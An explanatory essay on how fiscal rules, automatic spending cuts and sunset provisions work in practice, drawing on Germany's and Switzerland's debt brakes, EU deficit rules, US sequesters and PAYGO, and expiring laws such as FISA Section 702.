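In November 2025, the Bundesbank proposed a phased return to a permanent borrowing limit. After the current phase of higher deficits, a transition would begin in 2030, during which the ordinary budget would gradually pay for more of the defence spending. The permanent limit would follow. Merz has described only an informal safeguard, saying that if Germany's top credit rating came under threat, "we would have to slam on the brakes". In November 2026, Euronews' *Németország* (2026) reported that German debt was still growing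 and that a new report had called for immediate government action.

### Switzerland kept its limit and extended the deadline

The Swiss brake also had a difficult start. Tax revenue fell sharply as the brake came into force, and the federal budget had a large structural deficit. Meeting the ceiling at once would have required severe cuts in a weak economy, so parliament passed two packages of savings and gave the government until 2007 to remove the deficit in steps.

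After that, federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019, although the rule was designed only to keep it steady. Ministries regularly spent a little less than their budgets, and the government could not use the savings to exceed the ceiling later. Critics argue that Switzerland gave up useful investment as a result.

The pandemic led to about 30 billion Swiss francs of extraordinary spending. Under the six-year rule, the government would have had to offset this by saving more than 4 billion francs a year, in a budget of around 80 billion. Parliament instead changed the law in 2022 to extend the deadline to 2035. The extension was a considerable concession, but the spending stayed in the amortisation account and still had to be offset. Germany gave itself far longer, with a plan to repay its emergency debts of 2020 to 2022 between 2028 and 2058.

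Switzerland has also faced pressure to borrow for defence. In June 2024 the upper house rejected a proposed 15 billion franc fund for the army and Ukraine that would have been outside the normal ceiling. Parliament has been more flexible about the cost of looking after Ukrainian refugees, booking much of it as extraordinary spending.

The difference is due partly to drafting and partly to circumstances. Every overrun stays on the Swiss accounts until someone offsets it, and the law sets the deadlines. Parliament can extend a deadline, but it has to do so openly. Switzerland also began with lower debt and, as a neutral country outside NATO, has been under less pressure to rearm quickly. It has not yet faced as large a demand for borrowing as the one that led Germany to amend its debt brake.

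### The European Union enforces its limits selectively

Germany also has to comply with the EU's fiscal rules, which it pressed for in the 1990s. These set reference values of 3 percent of GDP for a government's deficit and 60 percent for its debt. A country that exceeds them can face an excessive deficit procedure, in which the EU tells it to correct the problem and can eventually fine it if it uses the euro. The European Commission assesses the figures, but national governments make the main decisions in the Council.

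By 2003, Germany and France had both run deficits above 3 percent of GDP for more than a year. The Commission recommended moving their procedures a stage closer to sanctions. On 25 November, the finance ministers fell short of the majority needed to adopt the recommendations and put the procedures on hold instead. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision, but it could not make the ministers vote for the next stage. The governments relaxed the rules in 2005.

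Smaller countries resented this, and after the euro crisis the EU changed the voting rule. Since 2011, the Council has been deemed to approve certain sanctions on euro countries unless a qualified majority votes against them. This reverses the default in the way Kamin describes, and should have made it harder for large countries to protect one another. But when Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the Commission recommended a fine of zero and the Council agreed. Automatic approval is of little use when the Commission, which has to propose the sanctions, does not want them.

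The EU activated its general escape clause in March 2020, during the pandemic, and kept it in force until the end of 2023, partly because of the war in Ukraine. Under rules reformed in 2024, each country has its own path for net spending, which excludes items such as interest payments and is adjusted for tax changes. According to a Bundestag document, the Commission records yearly deviations from the path in a control account, where overspending in one year can be offset by underspending in another.

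The EU introduced a large exemption almost immediately. From 2025 to 2028, a country that spends more on defence may exceed its planned deficit by up to 1.5 percent of GDP each year. The Bundesbank reports that the exemption applies to 14 of the 21 euro countries. It estimates that a country that uses the full exemption could have a debt-to-GDP ratio in 2028 about 6 percentage points higher than planned.

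The bank considers this exemption reasonably well designed, because it has a cap and an end date and applies to a recognised category of spending. It is more worried about a Commission proposal to include energy measures, worth up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total by 2028. These could range from power grids to heating for buildings, so governments could probably relabel spending they had already planned. The energy spending would normally have to fit within the 1.5 percent cap, but countries that had used up the cap on defence could add the energy spending on top.

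The Commission found that almost all euro countries at least broadly complied with the new limits in 2025, the first year they applied. It still expected debt to rise between 2025 and 2027, from 88.7 to 91.2 percent of GDP in the euro area and from 115.6 to 120.2 percent in France. The exemptions explain some of this, but the Bundesbank finds that many countries with high debts will miss their targets by much more than their extra defence spending. The rules measure yearly compliance mainly through net spending, so a country can comply while slow growth or weak revenue pushes its debt up.

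Germany may test the EU's fiscal rules again. In September 2025 the economist Niklas Potrafke warned the Bundestag that the defence exemption, the special funds and the states' new borrowing could together put the country in breach. The German finance ministry plans a deficit above the 3 percent limit for 2026, even after subtracting the permitted defence spending. The Commission relied on a more favourable forecast and did not open a procedure against Germany. It did open one against Bulgaria, which had already exceeded the limit with a deficit of 3.5 percent in 2025, while Germany's deficit that year was below it. The Commission will have to judge Germany's 2026 result in 2027.

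### Governments exceed their limits almost half the time

Germany's experience is common. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, a study for the International Monetary Fund by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), counted 122 economies with at least one numerical fiscal rule at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2000. It found that from 2004 to 2024, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and their debt limits 44 percent of the time.

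A country that exceeds a limit has not always broken the rule, because it may have suspended the rule lawfully or the limit may become binding only in a later year. But compliance was weak even between the financial crisis and the pandemic. From 2009 to 2019, about 60 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of other economies did not comply with their debt rules, and about 20 and 40 percent did not comply with their deficit rules. Advanced economies probably did worse on debt because low interest rates made it cheap to carry, and a government cannot reverse years of borrowing in one budget.

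According to the same study, more than two-thirds of fiscal rules now include an escape clause, over double the share in 2000. About 50 countries used such a clause or otherwise suspended their rules when the pandemic began, which let them support their economies without abandoning the rules. The number of active clauses fell slowly at first, from 52 in 2020 to 36 in 2023, then dropped to 10 in 2024. Many clauses do not require a government to publish a plan for returning to the limits. Governments in the West African monetary union suspended their common rules in April 2020. The agreement containing those rules then expired, and the governments have not formally restored it.

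Even without a suspension, deviations last a long time. Alonso and colleagues estimate that 58 percent of an excess deficit remains after a year. A typical excess of 1.9 percent of GDP would shrink to 1.1 percent after one year and about 0.2 percent after four. The deficit estimate may make the rules look more effective than they are, because it measures a return to the country's own average, which may itself be above the limit. Excess debt lasts longer, with 87 percent remaining after a year and about a quarter after ten.

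Many governments have changed their fiscal rules instead of adjusting their budgets to comply. More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules revised them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half of the countries in the sample loosened their targets. Others exempted some spending or public bodies from the rule, or postponed the deadline. Members of the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union, for example, gave themselves five more years, until 2035, to bring debt down to 60 percent of GDP.

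Correction mechanisms are supposed to prevent this drift. About 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules had one in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2000, but only about 10 percent of low-income countries with rules did. Some mechanisms require a government to publish an adjustment plan, while others set the size of the adjustment in advance.

Lenders appear to value the stricter kind of debt brake, which specifies corrections in advance. Alonso and colleagues cite research by Acalin and others that compared spreads in countries adopting such corrections with those in a "synthetic" control group, a weighted combination of other countries chosen to resemble them beforehand. A spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower. After six months, spreads were about 10 percent lower than in the control group, or 0.3 percentage points on average. After a year, they were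 more than 25 percent lower, or 0.75 points. A government that paid 0.75 points less on $10 billion of new debt would save $75 million a year.

Lower spreads show only that investors expected more discipline, and governments may not deliver it. Slovak law, one of the paper's examples of a pre-specified mechanism, requires a balanced budget once debt is high enough. But it exempts new governments from this requirement for two years, and Slovakia has changed governments often. The Commission's spring 2026 forecast, which the Bundesbank reproduces, has Slovak debt rising from 61.4 percent of GDP in 2025 to 66.9 percent in 2027, with a deficit of 5.4 percent. Even when a severe correction is written into law, politicians may not accept it when it falls due, as also happened with automatic spending cuts in the United States.

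### Careful governments may simply be more likely to adopt rules

Countries with better-designed rules tend to stay closer to their limits. Alonso and colleagues score rules on their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility, and find that countries with higher-scoring rules tend to have smaller excess deficits. The relationship is statistically significant in advanced economies but not elsewhere.

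This can't be attributed to the rules alone. Voters who dislike debt are likely to elect cautious governments and also to support strict rules, so borrowing might have been low anyway. According to the study, countries such as Colombia and Brazil first adopted rules to commit themselves to repairing their public finances after a crisis. Deficits usually fall as a crisis passes, so comparing the years before and after would wrongly attribute some of that recovery to the rule. The rule's effect can also be understated, because a government that lenders distrust may adopt a rule to reassure them, and its continuing difficulties then make the rule look useless.

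In 2020, the economists Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud tried to separate the effect of fiscal rules from that of governments already being careful, by using the spread of rules between neighbouring countries. A neighbour's reform can encourage a government to adopt a rule without directly changing how careful that government is. Countries with rules had smaller deficits in the raw data, but after the correction for carefulness, having a rule no longer had a clear effect on average, though well-designed rules still did. The method assumes that neighbours' rules affect a country's budget only by encouraging it to adopt its own. That is doubtful when neighbours share recessions and lenders, but the method is more convincing than a simple comparison of countries with and without rules.

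The same difficulty applies to Switzerland. The voters who strongly backed the brake also elect the parliament that applies it, so some of the fall in debt after 2005 would probably have happened without the formula. The German judgment of 2023 is clearer evidence that a rule can change what a government does, because parliament had already voted to use the €60 billion when the court blocked the move.

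## What happens when the automatic consequence is too harsh to accept?

A debt brake is supposed to require corrections that a government can accept. The US Congress has several times done the opposite and enacted what Kamin calls a loud alarm, a penalty meant to push politicians into a deal, with mostly poor results. Congress has usually cancelled or reduced the penalty, and the one large penalty that did last failed to produce the deal its drafters wanted.

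### The threat has to be both painful and credible

Suppose two parties are negotiating a plan to reduce the deficit. The plan would cause each party 5 units of political pain, and the automatic cuts would cause each 10, so both prefer the plan. But if the cuts would cause one party only 3, that party can let them happen, or hold out for a plan that puts nearly all the pain on the other side. The threat therefore works best when both parties dislike the cuts about equally.

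The parties can also pass a law cancelling the cuts, which costs neither of them anything at first. They will believe in the threat only if someone with the power to block that law would rather see the cuts happen than get no plan at all. This makes the threat hard to design, because a penalty that everyone hates is one that everyone will vote to cancel. (A company that promises to pause its own work, as Anthropic once did, can cancel without anyone else's vote.)

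The law professor Kysar (2019) concludes in *Dynamic Legislation* that it is almost impossible to get the size of the cuts right. Legislators evade or repeal cuts that are too severe and let cuts that are too mild take effect. Kysar considers the cuts in the American law of 1985 too severe and those in the law of 2011 too mild.

### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings threatened cuts of a third

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, or 5.1 percent of GDP. That December, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit of $171.9 billion for 1986 and $144 billion for 1987, then lowered the limit by $36 billion a year until it reached zero in 1991. The act left Congress and the president to decide how to meet these targets. If they failed, the president had to order a "sequester", a set of across-the-board cuts split equally between defence and other programmes.

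Senator Phil Gramm later testified that the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". Even so, the drafters protected much of the budget in case the cuts happened. They exempted programmes including Social Security, Medicaid and food stamps, and limited Medicare cuts to 1 percent in the first year and 2 percent after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) points out that the remaining programmes would therefore have to bear larger cuts, and that supporters of the exempt ones had less reason to bargain.

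The first sequester, for 1986, saved $11.7 billion, the most the act allowed that year. But in July 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Under the act, the budget offices of Congress and the president estimated the deficit, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, used their figures to set the cuts. The president then had to order exactly those cuts. Because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, the court held that the act unconstitutionally gave Congress control over carrying out the law.

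The drafters had foreseen that a court might do this. Under their fallback, Congress had to vote on the cuts as a joint resolution, so the cuts were no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic process by giving the Comptroller General's role to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). This solved the constitutional problem, but it meant that an official who works for the president made the deciding estimate.

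Congress also moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. It raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion and the 1989 target from $72 billion to $136 billion, which postponed most of the hard choices to later years.

*Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) shows that the next two sequesters were replaced or reduced. The $20 billion sequester for 1988 began in October 1987 and lasted until a budget deal replaced it that December. Congress reduced the one for 1990 from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. In the three years with sequesters, the actual deficit exceeded the target by an average of about $60 billion.

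By October 1990 a recession had begun, and OMB forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for 1991, against a target of $64 billion. The sequester would have cut the defence programmes it covered by 34.7 percent and the non-defence programmes it covered by 31.6 percent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years.

This is the best evidence that such a threat can work, since the plan was far larger than any sequester that had taken effect. But the same law effectively replaced the fixed deficit targets with caps on the spending that Congress sets each year and a "pay-as-you-go" rule, which required Congress to pay for new tax cuts or benefit increases.

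The new rules were easier for Congress to follow because a recession alone no longer put it in breach. The penalties could also be tiny. In 1991 a small overspend triggered a cut of $13 for every million dollars in the affected accounts, which took effect. No more sequesters followed under these rules, but from 2000 Congress had to pass special laws to avoid them. In December 2002 it set the remaining pay-as-you-go balances to zero.

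### Congress cancelled cuts to doctors' fees until they became impossible

Medicare's formula for doctors' fees began as an ordinary adjustment rather than a threat. A 1997 law set a target for spending on doctors based on their costs, the number of patients enrolled and economic growth per person. If spending rose above the target, the formula reduced fees. A cut of about 5 percent took effect in 2002. Doctors protested and warned that they might stop taking Medicare patients. From 2003 Congress overrode every scheduled cut, sometimes retroactively.

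Most of these overrides raised fees temporarily without changing the formula, so the postponed cut grew. Suppose a doctor's fee is $100 and the formula requires a 5 percent cut, but Congress cancels it for one year. If the formula then requires another 5 percent cut, the fee has to fall from $100 to $90.25, or almost 10 percent, at once. The cut due was more than 20 percent by 2010 and about 27 percent by 2012.

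The overrides also became more frequent. Congress passed five in 2010, at a combined cost of about $25 billion, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Congress had exempted these costs from the pay-as-you-go law it passed that February, so overriding one trigger did not count towards setting off another.

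Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, but disputes over doctors' pay continue. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that most doctors face an average cut of 2.31 percent in 2027, mainly because a temporary increase is expiring. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not provided money to prevent the cut.

### The cuts of 2013 took effect

In August 2011 Congress settled a dispute over the federal debt limit by passing the Budget Control Act. The act capped annual spending, saving about $1 trillion over ten years, and directed a committee drawn equally from both parties to find at least $1.2 trillion more. If the committee failed, automatic cuts of that size would follow, split between defence and other programmes. The drafters expected Republicans to find the defence cuts intolerable and Democrats to feel the same about the rest.

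The committee failed to reach a deal. Congress postponed the automatic cuts from January to March 2013, then let them begin, with about $85 billion due in the first year. Republicans opposed tax increases, and Democrats would not accept large benefit cuts without them. The two sides did not dislike the automatic cuts equally, because many Republicans turned out to prefer lower spending, even on defence, to a deal that raised taxes.

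Congress soon eased the parts that voters noticed. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights in April 2013, Congress acted within days to let the aviation agency move money and end the leave. Broader deals raised the spending caps by $63 billion for 2014 and 2015 and by $80 billion for the next two years. Deals in 2018 and 2019 each raised them by roughly $300 billion.

Kamin thinks the country may have ended up worse off than if the alarm had never existed. The cuts were a poor way to save money because their drafters designed them to be undesirable. Politicians would almost certainly have rejected the law if they had known the cuts would happen.

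The part of the sequester that covers Medicare and some other programmes that do not depend on annual spending bills still applies. It was originally due to end in 2021, but OMB (2025) lists a series of laws that extended it to 2032. The White House's *FY 2027 BBEDCA Sequestration* (2026) also lists another extension of the Medicare cuts, passed in 2026. Congress has repeatedly used the savings from such extensions to offset the cost of other laws, so it now has a reason to keep a penalty that it once hoped to avoid.

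### Congress has never carried out the pay-as-you-go penalty

The pay-as-you-go law of 2010 revived the rule of the 1990s. OMB keeps two scorecards of how new tax and benefit laws affect the deficit, one showing the yearly average over five years and the other over ten. For example, if Congress passes laws that add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, OMB enters $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. If Congress does not offset these costs by the end of its yearly session, the president must order cuts equal to the larger figure, $4 billion.

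No president has ever had to order these cuts, although Congress has passed many laws that increased the deficit. The Congressional Research Service calculates that from 2010 to 2025 Congress kept $10.2 trillion off the ten-year scorecard and removed another $6.8 trillion already on it. The law's escape clause for emergencies accounts for only about $2 trillion. Congress made most of the exclusions by writing into new laws that their own costs did not count.

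Congress has also postponed the penalty. The pandemic relief law of 2021 added about $2 trillion to deficits, according to *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. In December 2021 Congress moved the balance due in 2022 to 2023. A year later it moved the balances for 2023 and 2024 to 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The amount due in 2025 had reached about $1.7 trillion (White House, 2025) when Congress set the scorecards to zero in December 2024.

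The latest case followed the tax and spending law of July 2025. CBO (2025), Congress's budget office, estimated that the penalty would require $415 billion of cuts in 2026. But the 2010 law caps Medicare cuts at 4 percent, or about $45 billion, and exempts Social Security and many programmes for people on low incomes. The rest of the budget had only about $120 billion that could be cut. Cancelling all of it would have brought the total to $165 billion, about 40 percent of the amount required.

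OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) put the amount due even higher, at $529 billion. Congress had already set the scorecards to zero again in the November 2025 law that ended a government shutdown. They were still at zero in June 2026, according to OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026).

### The Medicare warning had no penalty

Legislators can avoid a penalty that is too harsh to accept by attaching no penalty to the trigger. The Medicare funding warning described earlier requires only that the president send Congress a proposal. President George W. Bush sent one in 2008, but the House suspended the faster procedure meant for such proposals, and Congress did not pass his.

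The indicator was also weak. Kamin agrees with critics that the 45 percent threshold has little meaning. A high share of funding from general revenue does not show that the programme is wasteful or short of money, since Congress always intended such revenue to pay for much of it. Legislators therefore had little reason to treat the warning as new information.

### Postponed penalties were the hardest to carry out

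The five triggers differed in what they required and in whether a missed correction added to the next one.

| Trigger | Largest consequence due | How politicians avoided it | Did the shortfall accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | About $83 billion of cuts for 1991 | Higher targets, then a new law | No, but the targets became stricter each year |
| Medicare doctors' fees | A fee cut of about 27 percent | Temporary laws, then repeal | Yes |
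| Budget Control Act | $1.2 trillion of cuts over nine years | A short delay, then deals to ease them | No |
| Pay-as-you-go law of 2010 | About $1.7 trillion of cuts in 2025 | Exemptions, postponements and resets | Yes |
| Medicare funding warning | A proposal from the president | Presidents or Congress ignored it | No |

The accumulation of overruns seems to have done the most damage. Switzerland also carries its overruns forward, but its government has years to offset them, whereas the American formula for doctors' pay and the pay-as-you-go law could require a large correction all at once. Each postponement made the next deadline less believable, which made another postponement more likely.

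Congress could override any of the four penalties with an ordinary law, though in the Senate that usually takes 60 votes. In principle, this gives the minority party something to bargain with. Republicans passed their 2017 tax cut without Democratic votes, but they needed some to pass the separate funding law that exempted it from pay-as-you-go. Democrats who refused would have shared the blame for cuts to Medicare, and enough of them voted for it. The penalty put more pressure on the tax cut's opponents than on the party that passed it.

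### An overridden trigger can still restrain spending

Counting overrides may make these laws look weaker than they were. Legislators have to find time for each override, win a vote on it, and possibly pay for it. Congress offset the cost of most of its overrides of the doctors' formula, largely with savings elsewhere in health care. It also usually raised doctors' fees by less than their costs grew. Because the default was a cut of 20 percent or more, doctors' groups had to spend much of their effort keeping fees where they were.

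*A Trigger...For Bigger Government* (2001), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, goes further, arguing that the modest sequester under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings significantly slowed the growth of federal spending. Growth did slow in the late 1980s, but the 1986 cuts were only about 1 percent of the budget, and a large military build-up was ending at the same time. Fear of further cuts may have held spending down more than the cuts themselves did, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the general worry about deficits that led Congress to pass the act.

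The pay-as-you-go rule probably had some effect in the 1990s, when Congress mostly followed it. But leaders of both parties wanted to reduce the deficit then, and the rule protected a deal they had already made. The current version supports the argument much less. When Congress cleared the scorecards in November 2025, it did not have to find savings in return, and a member who objected would have had to vote against reopening the government.

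## Does an expiry date make legislators reconsider a law?

In a sunset provision, the indicator is a date and the consequence is that the law ends. Kysar classes both sunset provisions and the automatic spending cuts as "prompting legislation" because Congress uses them to make itself act. American legislators have let a few prominent laws lapse, made others permanent and kept extending the rest, sometimes for only a few months at a time.

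### Inaction ends the law instead of keeping it

Repealing an ordinary American law normally requires both houses of Congress to agree and the president to sign, so either house or the president can keep the law in force by refusing. If the law has an expiry date, extending it past that date requires the same agreement, so any one of the three can usually end the law by refusing.

In *Temporary Legislation*, the law professor Jacob Gersen (2007) describes a debate in the first Congress over James Madison's proposal to put an expiry date on an import tax. Some members thought the date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress adopted the expiry date.

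Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that Congress would have to "deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" and vote on it in public, which would give the opposition a chance to warn voters. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, and even the constitution, to lapse after 19 years.

Hamilton assumes that legislators will judge the expiring law on its merits. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends instead on the permanent law that would take effect again, and on whether certain key legislators can accept a return to it. Suppose a temporary law has cut a permanent tax rate of 40 percent to 30. If the senator with the deciding vote would ideally like 36 percent, the senator prefers any rate between 32 and 40 to letting the cut expire, and will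 reject a renewal at 30 percent but accept one at 33. If the senator's ideal rate is 40, no renewal can pass, however well the temporary cut has worked.

### Some expiry dates are there to make a law look cheaper

An expiry date is different from a duty to review. Since 1998, American law has required the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications rules every two years and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. If the commission does nothing, the rules stay. (A postponed start date, like those in the EU's AI Act, is different again, because it delays a law rather than ending one.)

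Legislators also use expiry dates to reduce a law's recorded cost. If Congress may cut taxes by no more than $10 billion over ten years, a permanent cut could be worth $1 billion a year, but one that expires after five years could be worth $2 billion a year. If Congress later renews the larger cut for another five years, the total cost over the decade will be $20 billion.

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) describes how Republican leaders used expiry dates in the 2003 tax cut. Centrist legislators had insisted on a limit of $350 billion, and the expiry dates let the leaders fit in deeper cuts than a permanent law would have allowed. The budget rules encouraged this because official estimates assumed that tax cuts would end on time, but that large spending programmes would continue after their expiry dates.

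Supporters of temporary laws reply that Congress has to count the cost of a temporary tax cut again at each renewal, but counts the cost of a permanent one only once. Kysar objects that Congress can change the baseline, the starting point from which it measures costs. If the baseline assumes that an expiring tax cut will continue, renewing the cut appears to cost nothing.

### Congress kept most of the large tax cuts

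Most of the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts were due to expire by the end of 2010. Congress extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent but let the top rate rise again for individuals earning more than $400,000. The expiry date probably did matter for this small group, because President Obama wanted the higher rate but the Republican House would not have voted to repeal a permanent cut.

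The 2017 tax law followed the same pattern. Most of its cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025, but Congress made most of them permanent that July. Senate Republicans measured the cost against the tax rates then in force instead of the higher rates due in 2026, so roughly $3.8 trillion of extensions counted as free. Kysar had warned about this change of baseline 14 years earlier.

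Congress has renewed many smaller tax breaks almost by habit. The credit for research spending was temporary for more than three decades, and Congress often renewed it retroactively after it had expired. Legislators have little reason to examine a law before it expires if they can renew it retroactively.

### Two laws lapsed because enough legislators could do without them

In 1994, Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, adding the expiry date to win over sceptical members. The House voted to repeal the ban in 1996, but the repeal did not become law. By 2004, opponents no longer needed a repeal, because the ban would expire that year unless Congress renewed it. The Senate voted 52–47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September.

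New evidence was available from a 2004 study for the Justice Department, in which the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. One reason was that the law had exempted the weapons and large magazines people already owned. But most House Republicans had opposed the ban long before 2004, so the study cannot explain their position.

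The second law, passed in 2021, enlarged the tax credits for people who buy their own health insurance. Congress later extended the larger credits to the end of 2025, by which time about 22 million people received them. Democrats refused to vote for government funding without another extension, which led to a 43-day shutdown. They gained only a promise of a Senate vote on the extension, and they lost that vote in December. The larger credits ended on schedule, and many people's premiums rose sharply in January.

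This is some evidence against the idea that politicians avoid visible losses. Millions of people could see exactly what they were losing, as pensioners could with Social Security. But pensions keep rising if Congress does nothing, whereas extending the credits required 60 votes in the Senate. Each party could also blame the other for the lapse.

### Surveillance powers came up for renewal again and again

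After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire after four years. In March 2006, after short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. It later renewed those two several times, along with a provision from a 2004 law.

The renewal of 2015 is the best example of an expiry date leading to reform. Two years earlier, the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under one of the temporary powers. Supporters could not keep the programme just by blocking a repeal, because the power would expire on 1 June unless Congress renewed it. It lapsed for about a day before Congress restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020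 the three powers expired again. The two houses could not agree on a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress did not restore them.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had a longer run of renewals. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

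Opponents of the FBI's warrantless searches for Americans' data have used each deadline to demand a warrant requirement. In 2024 the House rejected one on a tied vote, 212–212. Congress renewed the surveillance power for two years and wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches into law. The number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the FBI had started tightening its procedures before the 2024 law.

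The next deadline was in April 2026. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) describes Congress postponing it for months in the hope of a consensus. Democrats then opposed an extension because of an unrelated dispute over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). A last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

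Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. A court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The court last approved the programme in March, so the Brennan Center for Justice, which favours reform, calculates that collection can last until 17 March 2027. The lapse therefore put much less pressure on Congress than had seemed likely from the expiry date.

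Supporters of Section 702 now want to restore it through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, which gives supporters a reason to hurry. More than 25 civil society groups have objected that adding it this late would avoid a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-November. If the supporters succeed, they will have renewed the law without the separate vote that Hamilton thought an expiry date would guarantee.

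### A popular law can expire too

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats. It expired at the end of its ten-year term on 30 September 2025, just as the government shut down. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports another lapse since then. Congress has kept reviving the law through temporary funding bills, most recently until 11 December 2026.

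The White House and industry both want a long renewal. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries are lobbying for protection until 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, is the obstacle. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. Like the dispute over Pulte, this shows how an expiry date can give power to people whose main demand is about something else.

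### Britain dropped a deadline that covered too much

In September 2022 the British government proposed that nearly all the EU rules Britain had kept after Brexit, apart from those in Acts of Parliament, should expire at the end of 2023. Ministers could save individual rules, but any they overlooked would lapse. The government did not have a complete list of the rules. Its public catalogue began with about 2,400 laws and grew to about 4,800 as officials found more.

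In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the general deadline. She said officials had been concentrating on preserving laws to reduce legal risk, which left less time for reforming them. Parliament instead approved a list of about 600 laws to revoke, many of them already obsolete, and kept the rest by default. The deadline made the government examine its stock of EU law, but there was too much to reconsider in 15 months.

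### Most American states tried regular reviews, and many gave up

Under a state sunset law, each covered agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Before the legislature decides, officials must assess whether the state still needs the agency. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, promoted these laws as a way to weaken interest groups' hold on agencies.

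By the early 1980s, 35 states had sunset laws, according to Kysar's 2011 article, but most of the broad ones did not last. The political scientist Richard Kearney counted about a dozen states that had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. Reviews were laborious and closed few sizable agencies. Colorado's first round of reviews cost $212,000 and saved $6,810 by ending three small agencies. The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, suspected that states had abolished only trivial regulations that they would have repealed anyway.

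Texas has the best-known surviving system. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission reports that since 1977 the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged about 50 others, saving around $1 billion. The commission is assessing its own work, but it has permanent review staff and reviews most agencies only about every 12 years.

Even in Texas, the threat of closure has limits. In 2019 legislators failed to pass a bill on the future of the state plumbing board, which left the board due to close. Governor Greg Abbott kept it open with an executive order, using emergency powers that dated from a hurricane two years earlier.

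Counting closures may miss much of the effect, because a legislature can use the threat of closure to change how an agency works. A study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, concludes that state reviews are best understood as a bargaining tool. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year and know less than the agencies they oversee, so a review gives them a rare chance to influence an agency's plans.

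In *the economic effects of sunset laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study that links economic gains more consistently to expiry dates for agencies than to expiry dates for individual rules. The gains varied a lot between states. Quandt warns that the dates become "symbolic deadlines" when nobody believes an agency will close. The link does not prove that sunset reviews caused the gains, since a state that takes reviews seriously may also be better governed in other ways.

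### New information or more lobbying?

Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful when legislators face a new risk. They know more at the second vote than at the first, and any initial panic has had time to fade. Lobbyists also have a reason to be honest, because legislators can punish them at the next renewal for misleading Congress. But Gersen accepts that legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully when they first pass it, and that a second vote is mostly wasted if the first decision was right.

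Kysar argues in a 2011 article that the second vote mainly benefits lobbyists and the politicians they support. Interest groups must return before each deadline, and legislators can collect campaign contributions each time. Frequent contact may also make legislators more loyal to the lobbyists than to the public.

The information gathered while a temporary law is in force can be misleading. If a tax cut is about to expire, people rush to use it, so it seems to have a larger effect than a permanent cut would. Under a temporary environmental rule, companies may instead put off expensive changes in the hope that the rule will end.

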